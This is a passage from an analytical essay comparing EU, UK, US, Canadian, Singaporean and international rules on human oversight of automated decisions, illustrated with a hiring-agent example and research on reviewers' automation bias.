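The judgment makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer. Before it, a lender could have a loan officer review the score and treat the score as mere preparation for the officer's decision. Now the officer's review may come too late, because the agency already made the relevant decision under Article 22 when it produced the score. To change that, the officer would have to depart from the score often enough that the lender no longer drew strongly on it.

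The court gave no percentage for how often a lender must refuse applicants with low scores before the score itself counts as a decision. "Almost all cases" is clearly enough. A 2023 commentary on the German blog Verfassungsblog points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. A lender that refuses 60 per cent of applicants with low scores, after considering their income and savings, would have a reasonable argument that the score is one factor among several. An agency can't fully control whether its score counts as a decision, since that depends on how its customers use it, and the same score could be a decision for one bank and not for another.

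The judgment also doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies when a single company calculates the score and its own staff follow it. If a bank does this, the argument about the missing explanation is weaker, because the bank has the information. The argument about circumvention still applies, since it would be odd if a bank could escape Article 22 by bringing the scoring in-house. In any case, staff who follow a score almost automatically would probably fail the authorities' test of real influence.

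### The tests in Britain, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22, which covers automated decisions. The new rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, have applied since February 2026. Under them, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in taking it. Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

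The Act also now generally lets organisations automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, and keeps the stricter prohibition mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender therefore gains less than a German lender from adding a human reviewer. If the reviewer's involvement is meaningful, the British lender doesn't have to provide the safeguards, but it could also lawfully automate the decision by providing them.

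The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must do. Under the British regulator's guidance on AI, written before the Act, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, and consider other factors as well as all the available input data. They should also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency completed in September 2025, make such a test binding. They apply to significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. A human counts as involved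 only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

| What the reviewer must have | EU authorities' guidelines | British regulator's guidance | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Competence to go against the recommendation | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output |
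| Material to examine | All relevant data | The recommendation, all available input data and other factors | The output and any other relevant information |
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Authority to go against the recommendation | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Force of the test | Guidance on a binding law | Guidance on a binding law | Binding |

The three tests are very similar. None sets a minimum time for each case or a rate at which reviewers should disagree with the system. This is reasonable, since a reviewer of an excellent system should rarely disagree with it. But it means outsiders can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by counting the decisions she has changed.

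An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor, but the agency removed this category in 2025. Suppose a company sells rankings of job applicants, and employers' recruiters study each ranking along with the CV before they choose. Under the final regulations, the rules don't cover the tool if the recruiter is qualified, however important the ranking was to her decision. In the EU, the ranking could still count as a decision in its own right under the SCHUFA reasoning if employers nearly always followed it.

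Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, so employers and lenders couldn't avoid it simply by having a person decide last. It also let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. The Act never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law still covers technology that materially influences a decision and still provides for human review after an adverse outcome.

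### The incentive to add a reviewer in name only

If a rule stops applying when a human takes part in a decision, companies have an incentive to add someone who does very little, because that costs least. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year. Reviewing each refusal for twenty minutes would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly twenty full-time employees. Reviewing each for thirty seconds would take about 830 hours, or half of one employee's year. If either review were enough to take the lender outside Article 22, the lender would pay nineteen or twenty more salaries for the longer one, which the law would not require.

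New York City's experience suggests that companies do use this kind of discretion. A city law requires employers to publish bias audits of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly, so a tool whose score is only a minor factor isn't covered. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from just 18. Some of the others may have used no such tool, and some may have ignored the law. The researchers couldn't tell, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered and don't have to publish that decision. The finding shows how hard it would be to detect an employer that hired sham reviewers, though it doesn't prove that any did.

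Defenders of these laws reply that adding a sham reviewer doesn't change which rules apply, because all the tests depend on what the reviewer actually does. The rules as written support them. A reviewer with thirty seconds, no access to the file and no power to disagree would fail the tests in the EU, Britain and California. The EDPS adds that formal authority may not be enough, because operators may be afraid to override a system that later proves right, or may feel unqualified to challenge it.

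The best-known court case on this point concerned Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that a specialised team of employees had reviewed the software's findings. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions.

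*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. Proper reviewers would cost far less, so a large company has good reason to take the test seriously.

The Uber litigation also shows why the strict tests may not deter everyone. Two courts disagreed about the same review team, and the drivers needed years of litigation and a union's help to get an answer. A single loan applicant is unlikely to go that far over one refusal. She may not even suspect that the reviewer was nominal if the company presented her convincingly as a real one, and a company that thinks its reviewer is good enough will not tell the applicant that the decision was automated.

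The GDPR's accountability principle helps because it requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The company has the records of how long reviewers spent, which files they opened and how often they changed a result, so it makes sense to require the company to produce them. A data protection authority could ask for a month of these records without waiting for a complaint. The strict tests probably prevent crude evasion by companies that expect an inspection, but they do less in the ordinary case, where a company hires honest reviewers, gives them too many files and never checks whether they still disagree with anything.

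Even if every company obeyed the tests, a conscientious officer could still misread a payslip or make the same mistake as the software, and the applicant would then have no right under Article 22 to have anyone look again. The law rests on the assumption that a human decision needs less protection than an automated one. That may often be true, but it isn't in cases like these.

### The EU proposal to amend Article 22

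The EU may soon make it easier to automate decisions openly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI omnibus already in force. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states shared some of this concern. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April from the presidency, presented a compromise that kept the prohibition and its structure but relaxed the exception for contracts. At present, a bank that says automation is "necessary" for a loan contract has to answer the objection that a loan officer could decide instead. Under a recital the Council of the EU (2026) considered in May, a human's ability to take the decision would not prevent the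 bank from automating it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the bank would have to choose the least intrusive one.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, as Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected Parliament's position in February.

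Privacy groups have reason to worry about a wider exception, but it could reduce the incentive for sham review. A bank that may lawfully automate its loan decisions doesn't need to pretend that a person made them. The applicant would lose whatever chance she had of a real human decision at the start, but would keep the right to demand one afterwards. Whether she would be better off overall depends on how much that right helps her.

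### What people can demand afterwards

When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) gives the affected person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a national law that authorises automated decisions must include these rights too.

Human intervention brings in a person who can change the result. The right to express a view lets the applicant supply facts that the software never had, such as that she missed payments during a month in hospital. The right to contest requires the organisation to deal with her objection, not merely note it. But the article sets no deadline, doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the team that runs the system, and doesn't specify what standard the reviewer should apply. A reviewer who only checks that the software worked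 as designed would not learn whether the design was fair.

People can't easily contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to give the material to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides. SCHUFA's blanket answer to OQ would therefore no longer be enough for a decision that falls under Article 22.

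Britain's similar safeguards require organisations to give people information about significant automated decisions and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The OECD's principles also support challenges but do not specify who should hear them.

California gives people the right to opt out of the technology before a business uses it. The business can generally avoid offering this if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output, considers what the person submits and has the authority to overturn the decision. The rules don't apply at all if a qualified person takes part in the original decision, but an appeal process is much cheaper because the reviewer only sees the cases that people bring.

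### Is contestability a kind of oversight?

The right to contest costs little to provide because nobody has to watch the system. A lender could run its software for a year without any employee looking at a refusal and still respect that right, as long as it had staff ready to answer complaints. A complaints team reconsiders individual decisions but doesn't monitor the system, so it does only part of an overseer's job. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because the operator can still act before an output takes effect.

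People can usually contest a decision only after the harm has begun. This may be tolerable for a refused loan, since the bank can reverse its decision the next week. A reversal is less useful to someone refused a flat that has since gone to another tenant, and it cannot undo a police search based on a false match. In these last two cases, a reviewer can at best arrange an apology or compensation.

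The system also depends on the affected person to detect its errors. She has to know that a decision was made about her, suspect that it was wrong, and have the time and confidence to object. If an algorithm never shows a job advertisement to women over fifty, they receive no rejection letter and don't know there is anything to appeal. People also rarely report errors in their favour, such as a credit limit that is too high.

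There are nevertheless good reasons to count contestability as more than a remedy. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three ways human oversight is supposed to make decisions fairer: correcting errors and bias, making someone answerable, and bringing in empathy and attention to individual circumstances. In the paper's example, a teacher talks to a struggling pupil and learns that he looks after his siblings. An overseer who has to hear the pupil's objection might find this out, but one who watches a stream of marks would not, so an appeal may serve the third aim better than supervision does.

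Appeals can also reveal faults in the whole system, but only if somebody looks for patterns in them. Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency used software to estimate people's fortnightly income from annual tax data, and demanded repayment of benefits based on those estimates. Tribunal members repeatedly told the agency that this method couldn't establish a debt. The agency accepted those decisions without appealing, but kept using the method on everybody else. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

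In Britain's 2020 exam grading, people contested the whole system at once. The exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. Students protested, and the government dropped the algorithm's grades four days after publishing the A-level results. Hundreds of thousands of separate appeals would have taken months, and university places would have been gone long before they finished. Students could protest together because they all got their results on the same morning, whereas loan applicants don't know who else the same software has refused.

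It seems best, then, to treat contestability as a way of correcting individual decisions that can support oversight but can't replace it.

### How often people appeal, and how often they win

There is little evidence on how often people use Article 22(3), because organisations don't have to publish how many requests they receive or the outcomes. The best figures come from American health insurance, where insurers must report denials and appeals. These decisions come from a mixture of staff and software, so the figures show how people respond to refusals in general, not how accurate AI is.

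KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov denied 19 per cent of claims for in-network care in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of the denials, and insurers upheld 56 per cent of those they reviewed on appeal.

In 2023, insurers offering Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval before treatment, according to KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 81.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed. Appeals therefore changed fewer than one denial in ten.

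The appeals' success rate of over 80 per cent can't be applied to all the denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. But some of the denials that nobody appealed must also have been wrong. If a quarter of those 2.8 million would have been overturned, about 700,000 people went without an approval they could have had, while appeals helped roughly 300,000. The quarter is a guess, though a cautious one given how often appeals succeed.

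Patients appealed more than ten times as often in the programme where they were still waiting for treatment, and often had a doctor who could appeal for them, than in the one where the question was who would pay a bill. A right to contest is probably most useful to people with an immediate need and professional help. An applicant who receives a two-line refusal from a lender has no such help and often doesn't know that there is something to appeal.

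## Where do the definitions conflict, and where do they only differ?

Different AI rules count an approval step, a stop button or a right to appeal as human oversight, and a company may have to provide several at once. Two requirements are *stackable* if a company can meet both by adding safeguards to one design. They are *not interchangeable* if meeting one doesn't show that the company has met the other. They are strictly *incompatible* only if no design can meet both.

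Most pairs of requirements are stackable but not interchangeable, meaning that a company can meet both, but meeting one doesn't satisfy the other. Two requirements would be incompatible if complying with one meant violating the other. A rule that permits automation can't be incompatible with a rule that requires a human decision, because a company can comply with both by having a human decide.

### An agent that rejects job applicants

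Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a vacancy. An AI agent reads and scores them, then emails a rejection to everyone with a low score. The employer could involve people in three ways:

- **Design A:** a recruiter approves each rejection before the agent sends it.
- **Design B:** the agent sends rejections without waiting, while a supervisor watches a dashboard and can stop it.
- **Design C:** the agent sends rejections with nobody watching, and a member of staff hears appeals from the people it rejected.

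Assume that these people are competent and have enough time, so that a design fails only because of how the employer arranged it.

Under the EU AI Act, the agent is high-risk in all three designs. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the draft guidelines, neither involving a human nor splitting the agent into separate programs would change that.

Design B is the closest to what Article 14 describes, provided that the dashboard lets the supervisor interpret and reverse individual rejections. Design A gives the recruiter more power over each case, but she sees one file at a time, so she may not notice that the agent has begun to mark down people with career breaks, and refusing approvals one by one is not a stop button. Design C fails because the European Commission's consolidated text requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", and someone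 who waits for complaints doesn't do that. If the provider supplied all the right tools, the employer is in breach of Article 26 because it assigned nobody to use them.

Design C comes closer than design B to meeting Article 22 of the GDPR. Both reject applicants by solely automated means, so both need one of the article's exceptions. Of the two, only design C gives applicants a person who can reconsider, which is one of the safeguards the article requires. Design A falls outside Article 22 if the recruiter really decides.

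The exceptions are hard for this employer to use. An applicant who fears losing the job is hardly free to refuse consent. The EU data protection authorities accepted in their 2018 guidelines that automated sifting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but recruiters can read 500 applications themselves. The proposed amendment to the GDPR would weaken that objection, and EDRi names employment as an area where automated decisions could become the default. How the GDPR and the AI Act fit together is also unsettled. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, were still preparing joint guidelines on this.

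UNESCO's Recommendation requires a final human determination if a rejection is "difficult to reverse". An employer can withdraw a rejection email the next morning, but less easily once someone else has signed the contract. If rejections do count as difficult to reverse, only design A provides the required determination. But design A lacks design C's designated staff member, to whom applicants can make submissions. The Recommendation also calls for a meaningful explanation of any decision unless its effects are temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, and for public oversight where appropriate. None of the three designs includes an explanation or public oversight.

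The OECD (2024) principles rule out very little, because they mostly leave the employer to judge what is appropriate. An employer with design C could argue that its appeals staff correct individual outputs and that management can switch the agent off. Designs A and B fall short more clearly, because neither gives rejected applicants information to help them challenge the result. All three designs would also need records that make the agent's decisions traceable.

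For Canada, the comparable user is a federal department that recruits its own staff. The Government of Canada lists public service appointments among the administrative decisions its directive covers, so the agent is in scope even if a recruiter makes every final decision. If the agent scores at Level III or IV, only design A is acceptable. At Levels I and II, the directive's 2023 wording allows all three designs. The government's 2024 proposal would have required people to take part in quality assurance at those levels, which nobody does in design C. It would also have required ways of challenging a decision to be "timely, effective, and easy to access", so the appeals desk in design C would have had to answer applicants before the job was filled.

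Singapore's framework favours design A for a reason unrelated to employment. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists "sending communications" among its examples of irreversible actions that may need human approval, and a rejection email is a communication. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said more firmly in answer to a parliamentary question that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, but designs B and C both allow this.

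An employer could satisfy Singapore's framework with something weaker than design A. IMDA describes a recruitment software company, X0PA, that keeps human checkpoints at stages such as shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters using its software see matching scores and the reasons for a ranking, and learn that the agents can misread unusual careers. This is sensible, but a recruiter who approves a list of 20 names also rejects the other 480 applicants, perhaps without opening their files. Although she has completed the checkpoint, those 480 rejections still look solely automated under Article 22.

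| Text | A: recruiter approves each rejection | B: supervisor can stop the agent | C: automatic rejections, with appeals | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incomplete: she can override each result, but also needs to see patterns and be able to stop the agent | Meets it, if the supervisor can interpret and reverse individual rejections | Fails: nobody oversees the agent while it runs | Guidelines on Article 14 have no date; the duties start in December 2027 |
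| GDPR, Article 22 | Outside the article, if she really decides | Probably fails: no clear exception, and no person for applicants to turn to | Probably fails: no clear exception, though appeals supply some of the safeguards | Whether a score that recruiters nearly always follow is itself the decision; the proposed wider exception for contracts |
| UNESCO | Partly meets it: a human determines the result, but nobody hears applicants | Fails if a rejection is hard to reverse; nobody hears applicants either way | Fails if a rejection is hard to reverse, but someone hears applicants | Whether a rejection is "difficult to reverse" |
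| OECD | Meets it, if applicants also get information for a challenge | Meets it, if applicants also get information for a challenge | Arguably meets it: staff can correct results and management can withdraw the agent | What is "appropriate", which the employer judges for itself |
| Canada (public recruitment) | Acceptable at every level, with defined points for human intervention at III and IV | Acceptable at Levels I and II only | Acceptable at Levels I and II under the 2023 wording | Which level the agent would score |
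| Singapore | Meets it: approval comes before the email | Falls short: the email goes out unapproved | Falls short: the email goes out unapproved | Whether approving a shortlist is enough |

No single design in the table passes every row, but a combined design could. A recruiter reads each file and makes the decision. A second person watches the overall pattern and can stop the agent. Rejected applicants receive reasons and the name of a third person who can reverse the result. The employer publishes its results by age, sex and disability, and lets outsiders examine the system. The employer would lose much of the labour saving it bought the agent for, which is a strong commercial objection. But none of the six texts forbids any part of this design, so for this agent no two of them are incompatible.

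### Where the requirements pull apart

The recruiter's involvement can take the employer outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't reduce the employer's duties under the AI Act or Canada's directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that carrying out the measures required at an impact level doesn't change the level. An employer could spend its whole oversight budget on recruiters and still have nobody doing the monitoring the AI Act requires.

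It is also unclear whether the recruiter should do that monitoring herself. The AI Act allows one person to do both jobs, but an employer that separates them, as Baum and Laux do, would need two people.

A requirement that a human decide is compatible with a requirement that a human be able to intervene, though the two can lead to different outcomes. The rejections in design A wait if the recruiter falls ill, while those in design B all go out even if the supervisor is ill. Article 14 allows the agent to send emails without approval but doesn't require it, so an employer can make the agent wait and still comply.

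IMDA recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, which would partly fix design B. The agent would pause whenever the supervisor logged off. This would close the worst gap in oversight, but when she is at her desk and doesn't intervene, she still hasn't made a decision about anyone.

A rule that requires a human decision is strictly incompatible only with one that requires the machine to act without waiting for it. Since July 2024, EU law has required new cars to have automatic emergency braking, which works without the driver's confirmation. No car could satisfy both that rule and a literal reading of UNESCO's paragraph on final human determination, though the conflict disappears if the paragraph allows an exception where waiting would itself cause the harm. Carmakers have no real dilemma either way, because UNESCO's Recommendation isn't binding.

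Control by the operator can also work against the person whom oversight should protect. Suppose the agent in design B gives an applicant a high score, but the supervisor rejects her because he has learned that she recently had a baby. He has disregarded the system's output, which Article 14 requires that he be able to do. Discrimination law forbids rejecting her for that reason, and Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, but the override works whatever his reason.

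The applicant needs protection that this supervisor doesn't control, such as an appeal to somebody else or access to her own data. That access may become harder to use. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their rights. It also cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. If the study is right, employers would keep the control over AI systems that the AI Act requires, while the people those systems judge would find it harder to check how employers use that control.

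Individual and public oversight can reveal different problems. Each of the 480 rejections might look defensible on its own, even if applicants over 55 are rejected twice as often as younger ones. A recruiter who approves rejections one at a time could easily miss this pattern, but published figures would show it. Those figures wouldn't show whether a particular 57-year-old should have had an interview. A recruiter also can't decide whether the employer should let software judge applicants at all, which is the kind of question UNESCO's public oversight is meant to address.

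Publishing results can harm applicants too. If only one person with a disability applied, figures broken down by disability would reveal what happened to that person. An employer can usually solve this by combining the figures for a year's vacancies. UNESCO accepts that transparency may have to be balanced against privacy. Canada has a more modest requirement that departments publish their impact assessments, so people can at least find out that a system exists and how risky the department considers it.

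### Is "incompatible" the right word?

There is a good case that calling these definitions contradictory overstates their differences. The texts mostly set minimums, which a company may always exceed. An employer could already build a system that combines their requirements, though it would be expensive. The OECD describes its principles as complementary and asks governments to cooperate on rules that work together across borders. UNESCO acknowledges that its values and principles may be in tension and calls for an assessment of each situation. Some of the differences are also desirable, because a benefits office and an insulin pump shouldn't have the same kind of oversight. Believing that the rules contradict each other also gives a company an excuse to follow only the cheapest one.

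The objection is that stacking works only if somebody notices that a safeguard is missing. Suppose a European vendor builds design B, truthfully declares that it meets Article 14, and advertises "human oversight" as a feature. A Canadian department has the same two words on its purchasing form, so an official ticks the box. The agent scores at Level III, where a human must make the final decision, but nobody hires a recruiter because the form shows that oversight is already in place. A company in Singapore buys the product because of the same advertisement and lets the agent send its emails without approval. In Europe, an employer tells a rejected applicant that its hiring is "subject to human oversight", and she reasonably concludes that somebody read her application.

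The vendor's declaration is accurate, but each buyer has treated it as the answer to a different question. A harmonised standard wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it counts only towards compliance with EU law. An employer with design A might make the opposite mistake and offer thousands of logged approvals as proof that it complies with the AI Act, although nobody was watching for a change in the agent's behaviour.

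Safeguards may also weaken one another. A recruiter who knows that applicants can appeal might approve rejections more quickly, and appeals staff might look less closely at a case because a recruiter has already approved it. IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse when several parties are involved in an agent's lifecycle. A company therefore can't simply add up the benefits of its safeguards, though three aren't necessarily worse than one.

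The Canadian official's error is unusually easy to make, though those who favour stacking can rightly reply that it was a misreading and that any law can be misread. The official would have to know both Canada's scoring rules and the five abilities in Article 14 to see that "human oversight" means different things on the form and in the advertisement.

One employer could comply with all six texts, so they are not incompatible, at least for an agent that screens job applicants. The more serious problem is that they are not interchangeable, and the shared phrase "human oversight" makes this hard to see for the people who have to rely on it. If the vendor had written "a supervisor can stop the agent but does not approve each rejection", the official would have known that the department still needed a recruiter.

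## Do human overseers catch errors?

A recruiter who must approve every rejection protects applicants only if she notices when the AI agent is wrong. Policymakers mostly assume that people can do this. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found that these documents rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that the ones that cite any evidence usually warn that people rely too much on algorithms. Ten of the documents concern controversial American tools for criminal justice and child protection, so the sample doesn't represent rules worldwide.

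### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all and overturns 60 per cent of the wrong decisions, which fixes 30 errors. She also overturns 10 per cent of the 950 right ones, which adds 95 errors. With the 20 errors she missed, 115 decisions are now wrong, more than twice as many as before.

In general, let *p* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns (her catch rate), and *f* the share of right decisions that she overturns (her false-override rate). Review lowers the number of errors only if

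*h·p > f·(1 − p)*

In the example, *h·p* is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03, so *f* must be below about 3.2 per cent. Even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than she removed if she overturned more than 5.3 per cent of the correct decisions.

The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system. If 300 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, she would fix 180 and wrongly override 70 correct ones, leaving 190 errors. A reviewer therefore has to become more careful about overriding as the system improves. But she may become less attentive, because people grow less vigilant when errors are rare, as the EDPS notes.

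The same arithmetic shows that agreement rates reveal little about how well people review a system's output. A perfect reviewer of the first system would agree with it 95 per cent of the time, and the reviewer who makes things worse would agree 87.5 per cent of the time. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they were careful.

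The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan. In the first example, review would still be worthwhile if each error the reviewer fixed were more than about 3.2 times as harmful as each one she introduced. The formula also assumes that every decision has a right answer, which is doubtful for many job and loan applications. And a reviewer may have a purpose other than accuracy. She can listen to the applicant, give reasons and answer for the result, which may matter to the applicant even if a machine would have made the same decision.

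### People and AI on the same task

Whether human reviewers improve on an AI system depends largely on which of the two is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision.

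To compare very different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54), but beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46).

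One of the experiments tested people on several tasks with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The hotel group must therefore have changed at least 5.5 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and the bird group must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its wrong answers.

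This supports Bainbridge's objection that people can't properly check a machine that makes better decisions than they do. It also limits the objection, because people who know more than the system can be very good reviewers.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 results also included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. But the pattern is the same as in 2024, and almost none of the studies appear in both analyses.

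*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors who worked with AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

The results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't show whether a particular bank or hospital should have reviewers. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. In the 2026 data, dividing the work was associated with better results, although the researchers warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause. A loan officer might add more by calling applicants whose income is unclear than by recalculating a score the software has already calculated well.

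### Automation bias and attempts to reduce it

An average improvement can hide the cases where the AI is wrong, which matter most for oversight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

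| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. However, the researchers had invented the product and deliberately built up trust in it, so the figures are evidence that review can fail badly but don't measure how often it fails in a hospital.

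*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much more reassuring result. In a randomised trial, pathologists' accuracy fell with AI help in only 0.6 per cent of observations, and they adopted a wrong AI answer to harmful effect in only 0.2 per cent. Accuracy improved more often than it fell. This is good evidence that the tool helped, but weaker evidence that the pathologists could catch its errors, because the percentages include all the observations in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 1 per cent of observations, for example, the pathologists would have adopted one in five of its errors.

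Explanations are a popular remedy. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), names misplaced trust and the opacity of a system's suggestions as two key obstacles to oversight. An explanation should reduce the opacity, but it can also increase the misplaced trust. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and its help raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they were more likely to adopt correct advice (77 per cent, against 34 per cent without such a source) but less likely to resist wrong advice (35 per cent, against 92 per cent). Some may have found the source convincing because they already believed the answer.

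This may help explain why research on explanations seems contradictory. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that explained itself. If most of a system's advice is right, anything that makes the advice more persuasive will tend to raise average accuracy, but it can also make the remaining errors harder for an overseer to catch.

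The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. An employer should therefore expect recruiters to correct fewer errors if they can accept an AI's rejection with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it. The writing requirement would probably also reduce mistaken overrides, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong.

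Other measures look promising but are far from a cure:

- **Deciding first.** Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Green accepts that this can improve results. It takes more time, however, and people like such systems less.
- **Practice with failures.** The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's mistakes during training, which can reduce automation bias. Green points to research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify.
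- **Expertise.** In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee doctors, more training greatly reduced automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09). With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.
- **Planted errors.** Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether she found them. This keeps screeners alert and gives them feedback.

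Feedback may be the most important of these, because reviewers often don't find out whether they were right. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

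The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One had no AI, and another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third used a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

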